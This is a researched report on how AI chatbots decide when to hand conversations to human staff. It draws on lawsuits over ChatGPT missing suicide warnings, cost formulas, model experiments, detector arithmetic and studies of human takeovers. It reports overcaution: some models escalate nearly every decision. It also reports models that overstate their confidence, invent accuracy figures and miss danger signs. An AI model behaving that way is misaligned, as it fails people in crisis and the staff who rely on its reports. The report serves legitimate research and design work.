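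Messages can also go unanswered when no detector is involved. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that the company did not respond to four notifications about suicide sent in 2025. If these reached an inbox that staff were supposed to read, a route to a human existed but nobody answered.

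### What courts have decided

The rulings in these cases have mostly concerned procedure. When Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* appeared, the court in *Raine v. OpenAI* had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' case and does not rule on fault.

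Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to pause a related federal suit over two deaths, because the Californian cases would not resolve all of its claims. An earlier case against the companion app Character.AI settled before a court could rule on the merits.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many independent failures there have been. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on a single day in October, all with the same lawyers and long identical passages. A few dozen cases also cannot show how often ChatGPT misses an emergency. OpenAI has said that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That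 Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

OpenAI responded to that overdose case much as it did to Wan's. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the version involved was no longer available and that today's safeguards "guide users to real-world help". Winters, Wan and Adam Raine all used GPT-4o, so their cases are weak evidence about how well current models recognise danger. They are better evidence about what happens after recognition, because a newer model does not add staff to take over the conversation, and guiding users to help is still a referral.

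### Why the known cases involve consumer chatbots

All of these people used ChatGPT as a general consumer product, with no nurse or fraud officer available to take over the conversation. OpenAI disputes how far its duties extend. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A bank or hospital would find it harder to argue that it had no duty to its own customer or patient.

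Failures of this kind at a bank, insurer or clinic are less likely to become public, so the documented cases cannot show that they are rare. The Raine and Rottenberg cases came to light because someone close to the user found the conversations on a device or in an account. A bank keeps its chats mainly in its own records, and a clinic must keep its patients' messages confidential. Either may also settle a complaint privately. If the bank customer lost her savings, she would report the man on the phone, and an investigator might examine the payment without reading the half-sentence she had typed about the fraud team.

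The nearest evidence from professional services is a call that nobody at 988 answered in Washington State's pilot, and three conversations about self-harm that both of Ash's layers missed. Neither finding includes a known injury or death, but both kinds of failure could lead to one.

A bank could find its own cases without waiting for a lawsuit. It already knows which customers have reported losing money to a scam, and it could read what they wrote to the chatbot in the days before. This would miss victims who never report a loss, and it would not measure the overall failure rate. But it would find missed warnings with far less reading than a random sample of chats would require, and each one could be used to test the next version of the chatbot.

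## Where to set the point of escalation

The threshold hardly mattered in the Raine case, because even a strict one would have produced 23 alarms about the same boy. The bank customer gives only one warning, in half a sentence. The chatbot passes her to a member of staff only if its uncertainty exceeds the limit the bank has set. If that limit is too high, she stays in the chat, and if it is too low, staff receive so many harmless conversations that hers has to wait.

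### Weighing a transfer against a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. An AI agent has made a prediction and can either act on it or pass the decision to a person. Passing it on costs *T*, the price of the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and *E* if it is wrong. If the prediction has a probability *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *T* < (1 − *p*)*E*, which rearranges to

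*p* < 1 − *T*/*E*.

Suppose handing a conversation to a person costs the bank £6 in staff time and an error by the chatbot costs £600. The chatbot should then act on its own only if it is more than 99% likely to be right (1 − 6/600). If it is 98% likely to be right, it should escalate, because acting would cost £12 on average. At 99.5% it should act, because the average cost falls to £3.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which varies between requests. If a mistake could cost a customer £20,000 in savings, the threshold rises to 99.97%. A bank that used the same threshold for every request would be too cautious about explaining a fee or too relaxed about raising a limit.

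The formula assumes an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of being right. If the agent overestimates that chance by five percentage points, it will act on predictions that are only 94% likely to be right, at an average cost of £36 each. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further.

The formula also assumes that staff always decide correctly. If they would make the same £600 mistake 1% of the time, escalating costs £12 on average, and the threshold drops to 98%.

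### What eight models do when they can escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what thresholds eight models use by giving them decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. Each model first made a prediction, then was shown that prediction and either acted on it or escalated. The prompt included a statistic showing how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan.

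All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but their implicit thresholds for escalating differed widely. The researchers estimated each threshold by fitting a line to the model's choices and finding the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Correct if an error costs |
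|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 transfers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 transfers |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 transfers |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 transfers |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 transfers |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 transfers |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even if its predictions were always right. Size does not predict how readily a model escalates. GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano, while the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one. A bank that switched to a cheaper model from the same developer could therefore see its number of handoffs change sharply, even with the same prompt.

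The models were also poor judges of their own accuracy. When the researchers removed the statistic and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, 66% of the results showed overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was close to its true accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but its estimates for individual groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

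### Stating the costs in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad a mistake is compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence stating that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. They then counted how often two of the models made the better choice by that measure.

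| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, perhaps because OpenAI does not let users switch its reasoning off completely. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the prompt contained both numbers the model needed. A bank's chatbot would lack one of them, the statistic on its own accuracy.

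Training worked better, as long as the prompt gave the accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which its training had not covered. When the prompt left out the accuracy, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

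The 84% also overstates how well the model decides when to escalate, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50. When an error costs 50 times as much as a transfer, any invented accuracy in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. At the bank's ratio of 100, the same invented accuracies would send every conversation to staff.

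### Whether a stated threshold moves a model

Other experiments suggest that models respond more reliably to the wording of an instruction than to a number in it. These experiments use factual questions and let the model abstain (decline to answer) instead of escalating, but the reasoning is the same for both. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows this with a scoring rule that rewards answering only when the chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. The paper adds that such a rule gives the model an incentive but no knowledge of its true chance of success.

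The most encouraging result is that four models abstained more when their prompts stated a higher threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on more than 4,000 short factual questions. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were not nearly cautious enough.

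In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of the reward for a right one to 100 times that reward. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, the same threshold as in the bank's example. But the ten models in their main comparison, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

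Scores improved when Wang and colleagues used ordinary software to apply the threshold to the confidence each model had reported, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On the hardest questions, with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This was still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question, because the software couldn't correct the model's inflated confidence.

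*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on small open models that separated the effect of a prompt's wording from that of its stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, but a compliance officer who saw only the increase to 91% might conclude that they were obeying the threshold.

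Moon also tried an external threshold, after correcting the models' confidence against questions with known answers. At 50%, this worked clearly better than the prompt. But at 75%, it did worse than the prompt when the correction was made on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. A bank would therefore need to calibrate its threshold on its own conversations, and check it again when customers start asking about something new.

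A model's confidence does seem to affect whether it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models it covers. It is harder to move the cut-off for abstaining to the level set in the prompt. Training can move it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers during training produced models with different levels of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty.

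The commercial models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, Wang and colleagues, and Kalai and colleagues tested all date from 2025. Current ones may follow a stated cost more closely, as GPT-5-mini's gains from reasoning suggest. Until somebody tests them, a bank that relies on a prompt alone has good reason to describe the signs of danger in words, as the sample instruction above does, rather than trust a line such as "escalate if you are less than 99% sure". It can then count how often the chatbot escalates and adjust the wording by trial and error, but it may have to do this again when it changes models.

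### When the chatbot is right and should still hand over

All these thresholds concern a model's uncertainty about its own answer. When the bank customer asks how to raise her payment limit, the chatbot may have a correct answer with 99.9% confidence. Under the cost rule, it should then answer her.

The bank can keep the arithmetic if it estimates whether the customer needs a person instead of whether the chatbot's answer is right. Let *q* be the probability that she needs one, and suppose that failing to transfer her when she does costs £600. Leaving her in the chat then costs £600 × *q* on average, so a £6 transfer is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 1%. Her mention of a fraud team that wants her to move her savings puts *q* far above that. The bank would have to measure *q* separately, because the chatbot's confidence in its answer doesn't measure whether she needs a person.

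Some handoffs do not depend on probability. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for workplaces where people and AI agents share tasks, gives agents separate categories for insufficient evidence, conflicting policies, and decisions beyond their authority. An agent can be certain of the facts and still lack the authority to act on them. Similarly, a European consumer who asks to speak to a person before signing a contract with a bank has a right to do so, whatever value the bank places on the handoff.

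*Think Before You Act* (2026) adds irreversibility as a reason to escalate. It requires an agent to stop and refer the decision to a person if a rule forbids the action, if nobody can undo it, or if the agent is unsure whether it is allowed. A bank could easily misapply the second condition by treating an increase in a payment limit as reversible. The bank can lower the limit again, but it may never recover money that leaves the account in the meantime.

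### Why most alarms are false

The arithmetic for the bank is the same as for a monitor looking for the rare ChatGPT messages about suicide. Suppose the bank has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are urgent. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the urgent conversations, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it leaves 98% of the rest unflagged.

The detector catches 450 of the 500 urgent conversations and misses 50. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 99,500, or 1,990 conversations. Only 450 of its 2,440 alarms are therefore correct, a precision of 18%, so staff have to open five or six flagged conversations on average to find an urgent one.

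If the bank raises specificity to 99.5% without losing sensitivity, false alarms fall to about 498 and precision rises to 47%. A gain of 1.5 percentage points removes three-quarters of the false alarms because nearly all of the bank's conversations are non-urgent. If the bank only moves the threshold on the same detector, it will usually miss more urgent cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. The last row of this table shows a much more extreme version of that trade-off.

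| Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% | £44,600 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 450 | 50 | 498 | 47% | £35,700 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 300 | 200 | 100 | 75% | £122,400 |

In the cost column, each alarm costs £6 and each miss costs £600. The detector with the best precision is by far the most expensive because it misses 150 more people. At these costs, alarms that are right less than one time in five are still well worth the money, provided there are enough staff to answer them and the staff keep taking them seriously.

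Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for Intercom's classifier. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 98% for the first detector.

Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision in live use unless urgent cases are equally common in both. For example, NatWest's handoff model scored above 90% on scripted tests but would probably score much lower in the bank's ordinary chat. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* accounts for this difference by projecting the precision of three detectors at different rates of crisis messages. A bank could ask any supplier for the same projections.

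Real conversations with Ash, the mental health chatbot, give a sense of what is achievable. In a random sample of 600 that clinicians read, the language model used to audit Ash flagged all six conversations with signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and five of the other 594. Stamatis and colleagues report this as a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 54.5%. With the same error rates but the bank's lower share of urgent cases, precision would be about 37%. Because the sample is small, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%, which for the bank would mean anywhere from roughly 1,900 false alarms a month down to 300.

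In the same audit, a more sensitive setting more than doubled the number of flagged conversations but uncovered no further failures. The auditing model read each conversation four times. In the September 2025 batch of 10,000, it flagged 258 conversations in at least three of the four readings, and another 318 in only one or two. Among those 318, clinicians found no case of an at-risk user going without crisis resources.

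### Repeated checks and limited staff

A monitor that checks every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.995^10). To reach 98% specificity for whole conversations of that length, the bank would need about 99.8% for each message. The bank should therefore ask suppliers whether their published figures are for single messages or whole conversations.

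*LEASH* (2026), a system in which a weak AI agent can call in a stronger one, bases its escalation threshold on how often it can escalate. Its developers run the weak agent on a set of reference tasks, record the highest uncertainty score in each, and set the threshold so that the desired share of tasks exceeds it. Basing the threshold on the scores of individual steps would usually escalate more tasks than planned, because one high score in a task is enough to trigger escalation.

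A bank with 20 fraud officers could use this method to match the number of alarms to what they can handle. The drawback is that the number of urgent customers the bank misses then depends on its budget, and nobody has to record that number. If a bank has 500 urgent customers a month and can take 400 alarms, it will miss at least 100 of them even with a perfect detector. The cost rule at least gives those misses a price, which managers can compare with the salary of another officer.

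CHAP suggests making each escalation cheaper. An agent can send a member of staff a short multiple-choice question, continue the task while it waits, and use a default if nobody replies in time. If such a question costs £1 instead of £6, it is worth asking whenever the chance of urgency exceeds about 0.17%. The default has to be safe, which for the bank customer would mean leaving the limit where it is.

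### Scoring a decision to escalate

An auditor judging a chatbot's escalations has to establish whether each conversation warranted escalation and whether the chatbot escalated. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a test of customer service conversations around these two questions. They count escalation as warranted once a customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, in any words. They count it as having happened if the chatbot's last reply connects the customer with a human agent, which is closer to a handoff than to a referral. The 286 test conversations are split about equally among the four combinations of warranted or unwarranted and escalated or not.

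| | Chatbot escalated | Chatbot did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation warranted | 74 (correct) | 69 (missed) |
| Escalation not warranted | 70 (false alarm) | 73 (correct) |

Language models then had to decide whether the chatbot had acted correctly. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, and the small GPT-5.4-nano 56%, barely better than guessing. When Mazza and Levi broke the policy into simple questions for GPT-5.4-nano and let ordinary code combine the answers, its score rose to 82%. This supports using separate parts, at least where the rule involves counting.

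It is also a warning to banks that use a model to grade their chatbot. A grader that is wrong 11% of the time would give 11,000 wrong verdicts in 100,000 conversations, far more than the number of urgent cases. The rule would not protect the bank customer either. She mentions the fraud team only once, so a chatbot could keep her in the chat and still follow the policy.

Many researchers combine precision and sensitivity, which they call recall, into a single figure known as F1:

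F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses F1, which combines precision and recall, to score whether AI agents ask for help at the right moments. An agent that rarely asks can have high precision but low recall, while one that asks too often has high recall but low precision. F1 is low in both cases, which makes it harder to score well by always or never asking.

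But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not match a bank's priorities. The three detectors in the cost table have F1 scores of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.67. The detector with the highest score misses 200 urgent customers and costs more than two and a half times as much as either of the others. A bank should choose between detectors by the cost of their errors, or at least decide what sensitivity it requires before comparing them.

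### Deciding too early or too late

Even when escalation is the right decision, it can come too early or too late. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early paper on chatbot-to-staff handoffs, proposes a score that gives credit for a handoff within a few turns of the right one. An adjustable weight makes late handoffs count for more than early ones, or the reverse, depending on whether the company cares more about customers' experience or staff time. The follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), weights early and late handoffs equally.

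Giving early and late handoffs equal weight is hard to defend in an emergency. An early handoff wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, while a late one may come after the customer has sent her savings. Counting turns also leaves out what happens in them. If the chatbot raises her limit in a single turn, she could lose everything, whereas three more turns of small talk would do little harm. Lateness matters even in ordinary service. In Alibaba's field experiment, staff who took over after a customer's frustration had built up were much less able to rescue the conversation.

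Deciding early is also risky, because the evidence is still coming in. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, measured this with transcripts of 60 simulated emergency call-outs. After every two utterances, a model had to name a diagnosis or defer. Claude Opus 5's first diagnosis was right in 82.8% of cases and GPT-6 Sol's in 75.0%, although GPT-6 Sol tended to reach the correct diagnosis sooner. Both ran without step-by-step reasoning. A clinician who read the same transcripts gave the right first diagnosis in 68.3% of cases and the right final diagnosis in 90%, compared with about 80% at the end for the two models.

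A model can easily gain speed by sacrificing accuracy. When Ge and colleagues trained a small model with rewards alone, without first showing it examples of when to defer, it often reached a correct diagnosis early, but its first diagnosis was right only 41.7% of the time.

A chatbot that only has to get help can decide sooner than one that has to make a diagnosis. As Ge and colleagues point out, a confused patient might have low blood sugar, a stroke or an overdose. All three require an ambulance, so the chatbot can escalate before it can tell them apart.

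The right threshold can also change during a conversation. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as a stopping problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between calling for help now and continuing in order to learn more. Shaikh proves that, under certain assumptions about the evidence, the best policy is a threshold that varies over time. The paper's experiment passes programming tasks from a small model to a larger one, but a model handling a bank's conversations faces the same choice.

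Suppose the chatbot estimates from the bank customer's aside that there is a 30% chance she is in danger. It could transfer her at once for £6, or first ask whether the fraud team called her or she called them. If her answer shows whether she is in danger, asking first avoids an unnecessary transfer 70% of the time and saves £4.20 on average. If she is in danger, though, the delay may cost her the £600. The question is worth asking only if the delay adds less than about 2.3 percentage points to her chance of losing the money (4.20 / (0.3 × 600)). A ten-second question probably meets that test if the limit is unchanged and payments are on hold, but almost certainly fails it if the chatbot raises the limit while waiting for her answer.

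## What happens after a person takes over

The cost calculations for escalation assume that a correct transfer prevents the harm. If staff answer too late or misunderstand the problem, a correct transfer saves the bank less than the £600 in the example. All three views share this assumption, because each relies on the customer reaching somebody who can help her.

### The Alibaba field experiment

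*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a test of human takeover on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. From 15 August 2024, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that answered routine enquiries, while continuing to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started, so the researchers could compare how each group changed. Only 39,432 (5.8%) were routine enquiries of the kind the agent could take.

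The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, how customers rated it out of five, and whether they came back about the same problem within seven days. Only 17% of chats received a rating.

Routine chats became about a sixth shorter in the group with the agent, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts did not clearly change in the main analysis. Ratings rose by 0.09 points on chats that did not involve the agent, apparently because workers with fewer routine enquiries switched away from these customers less often.

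These averages combine chats that a person took over with chats that the agent finished alone. To separate them, the researchers sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how a person became involved. They matched each one to a chat that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. The paired chats had similar opening messages, problems, customers and workers.

| How a person became involved | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
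|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in before any alarm | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 percentage points | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which gives 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6% for duration. The table converts them.)

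Human takeover preserved the quality of service when the agent had reached the limit of its ability, but it took longer. Takeover did not restore quality after the software had detected frustration. Results were better when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement. Ratings then fell by much less than after a frustration alarm, and customers came back less often, although the second result is statistically weak.

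### Late takeovers or harder chats?

The researchers think timing explains most of the difference. Frustration alarms tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already unhappy, whereas takeovers started by supervisors or the other alarm usually came earlier. Workers also seemed to try less hard after a frustration alarm. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in the other takeovers, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 57% or 58%. They showed about as much empathy as in the other takeovers. The researchers compare the apparent drop in effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will make a difference.

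This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the agent but did not randomize whether they took over a chat early or late. The matching compares chats that started alike, but the frustration group contains only those that later went wrong. Some human-handled chats that started the same way would also have gone wrong, and the comparison averages them with the ones that went well. Supervisors may also have taken over the chats that looked easiest to fix. A better test would randomly vary when the alarm reached the worker in chats with the same level of frustration.

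The last row of the table shows that customers gave the agent low ratings even when nobody stepped in, but they were no more likely to get in touch again. Much of the fall in ratings after a frustration alarm may therefore reflect dislike of the agent that carried over to the worker. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that these takeovers left problems unsolved.

Pay may have affected all the takeovers. Alibaba paid workers by volume for routine chats, and by both volume and quality for other chats. If a bank rewards its fraud officers for closing chats quickly, they could put the same low effort into the chats they take over, however good the bank's detector is.

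Retail service is also a poor model for an emergency. A shopper with a late refund can come back next week, but the bank customer could lose her savings while she waits. Her rating would also mean little, because someone who believes the fraudster may be furious with the officer who blocks her payment. Still, the experiment is a reason for the bank not to use frustration as its main trigger, because the frustration alarm came late even for the problem it was designed to detect.

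### When a warm transfer is worth its cost

Dada and colleagues model the transfer decision from the organisation's perspective. In their gatekeeper model, a front-line agent tries a series of solutions. After each failure, the agent can try the next one, make a warm transfer to a specialist, or make a cold one. A warm transfer takes up the agent's time, including any wait for a free specialist, while a cold one takes extra time from the specialist.

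If the agent is going to transfer the customer, a warm transfer is the better choice when

*R* × [*τ* − 1 + (1 − *A*)/*a* + *Q*/*q*] < *C*.

*R* is the value of a minute of the agent's time, *τ* is the number of minutes the introduction takes, and *C* is the extra specialist cost of a cold transfer. *A* is 1 if a specialist is free now and 0 otherwise, and *a* is the chance that one is free in any minute. *Q* is 1 if another customer has just arrived, and *q* is the chance of an arrival in any minute. The −1 comes from counting time in whole minutes. The last term is there because the basic model has no queue, so a customer who finds the agent busy leaves, and the agent must later wait for another.

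Suppose a minute of the agent's time is worth £1, an introduction takes three minutes, a customer arrives every two minutes on average, and a busy specialist takes five minutes on average to become free. The left side of the formula, the cost of the agent's lost time, is then:

| | Specialist free | Specialist busy |
|---|---|---|
| No new customer | £2 | £7 |
| New customer | £4 | £9 |

If a cold transfer costs an extra £5 of specialist time, the agent should make a warm transfer only when a specialist is free. If hiring more specialists cuts the average wait from five minutes to two, the costs in the right-hand column fall to £4 and £6, and a warm transfer is also worthwhile when no specialist is free, provided no new customer has arrived. As the agent's time becomes more valuable, cold transfers become the better choice in more situations.

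The formula leaves out harm to the customer. If a cold transfer made the fraud officer five percentage points more likely to miss the fraud, and a miss cost £600, the transfer would add an average of £30 in losses. That is more than any figure in the table, so the officer should get a warm transfer even at the busiest time. The formula also ignores the customer's wait in the second queue, because it assigns the same cost to a cold transfer whether or not a specialist is free.

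Dada and colleagues assume that a chatbot's time costs almost nothing and that it cannot make warm transfers. If a language model can make them, *R* falls close to zero and, under the formula, a warm transfer is always the better choice. The bank would still need enough officers to receive the transfers.

### How many people use a crisis number

Many services have no officer or nurse to receive a transfer, so they give the user a telephone number instead. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One respondent found the repetition frustrating and went to sleep. But 20% sought professional care after the chat, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

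The respondents were volunteers, most of them satisfied with the chatbot, and only four said they had turned to it because of active suicidal thoughts. A crisis line may not have seemed right for the others. But *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) found the same result in people at higher risk. The study followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. When a participant reported more than minimal intent, a simple automated tool offered crisis services, asked what stood in the way, and tried to correct misconceptions. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time, but nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards.

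Participants mostly said the services would not help, they wanted to cope alone, or calling took too much time or effort. The researchers had set a low trigger so that more people would see the tool, and many may not have needed a crisis line then. Zero out of 36 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. An earlier trial of a similar tool, which Coppersmith and colleagues cite, found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services, so prompts can work in some settings.

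People follow through much more often on referrals from human counsellors. The review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers to the line that later became 988. Counsellors had referred them to health care, and about two weeks later 41.9% had followed through. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports a similar figure, 48.6%, for 247 young users of krisenchat, a chat service with human counsellors.

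The counsellors recommended therapists, school psychologists or parents, while the chatbots recommended a stranger on a crisis line, so these figures do not measure the advantage of a human over a chatbot. Among the American callers, 76.7% of those already in treatment followed through, compared with 26.1% of the rest. More patients might therefore follow through if a health service referred them to a clinician they already know.

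People also have reasons to avoid crisis lines. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a mental health professional said that being given only a crisis number could feel like the AI was "hanging up", and a user avoided 988 after it checked their location. CNN (2023) reported a national survey in which a quarter of people said they would be very likely to use 988 in a future crisis. Among people in severe distress who had tried it, fewer than a third said they were very likely to use it again.

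The 988 line probably helps people who call it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) cites a study in which suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the earlier trend after 988 launched, or 4,372 fewer deaths by the end of 2024. According to PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths*, the researchers could not be certain that 988 was the only cause, but they found no similar change in England, which had no comparable new line. This evidence supports getting people to a counsellor, and it makes the low uptake of chatbot referrals more serious.

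A chatbot could do more than repeat the number. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests whether chatbots keep recommending outside help through up to ten refusals, and whether they ask what is stopping the user. A chatbot could also involve someone the user has already chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 to connect users at risk with a person they trust. The article warns that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

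### When clinicians make the first call

A health service can have its own clinicians call the user instead of relying on the user to call. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested this with Sona, a mental health chatbot. In the first phase, 81 of 624 participants reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire, and each report alerted a team of clinicians. The clinicians first tried to reach people after a mean of 11 minutes and a median of about five and a half, but they reached only 25 of the 81 (31%).

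In the second phase, a language model also checked finished chats for signs of danger, and clinicians could send text messages as well as call. They reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered an alert (42%). Text messages probably helped, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, but the second group also had worse symptoms to begin with, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The 11-minute figure is the time until clinicians first tried to make contact, and the people they reached may have waited much longer to speak to someone.

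One participant's case shows how large that difference can be. This person triggered an alert at the start of the study. The alert was fast and correct, but the clinicians could not reach the person by phone, email or text. A month later, after another alert, the person replied by text and described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police found the person, who denied any intent to die.

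In the first phase, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached by phone used the chatbot again, for a total of 444 conversations. The clinic could have tried to arrange the call in one of those chats. It could also warn people more clearly about the call, since several of the seven participants interviewed were surprised by it, though they mostly appreciated it. The section on a guaranteed route covers the wider privacy objection.

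### When most alarms do not need urgent action

Sona's clinicians completed 71 assessments in the second phase. They found an acute risk in one, a less immediate risk in 40, and no risk by the assessment's criteria in 30. Staff who see results like these every day may start to respond slowly or stop checking carefully, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The records showed no sign of this. The clinicians documented their response to all 365 alerts across the two phases, partly because the software kept prompting them until they did.

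This is encouraging but does not show that staff can cope with a steady stream of alarms. The study was short, the team knew it was being studied, and a complete record does not prove that every assessment was careful. The bank in the earlier example would have 2,440 alarms a month, most of them false. Alibaba's workers put less effort into chats that seemed beyond rescue, which suggests that staff can answer an alarm without doing much about it.

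The bank can reduce the workload by letting officers dismiss false alarms quickly. If each of the 2,440 alarms took ten minutes, they would take about 407 hours a month, or nearly three officers at 140 hours each. If an officer could recognise a false alarm from the transcript in two minutes and spent ten only on the 450 real cases, the total would fall to about 141 hours, or roughly one officer's work. The bank would still need more than one officer to cover nights and weekends. In the second phase of the Sona study, when clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays only, eight of the 50 alerts from chats came at the weekend.

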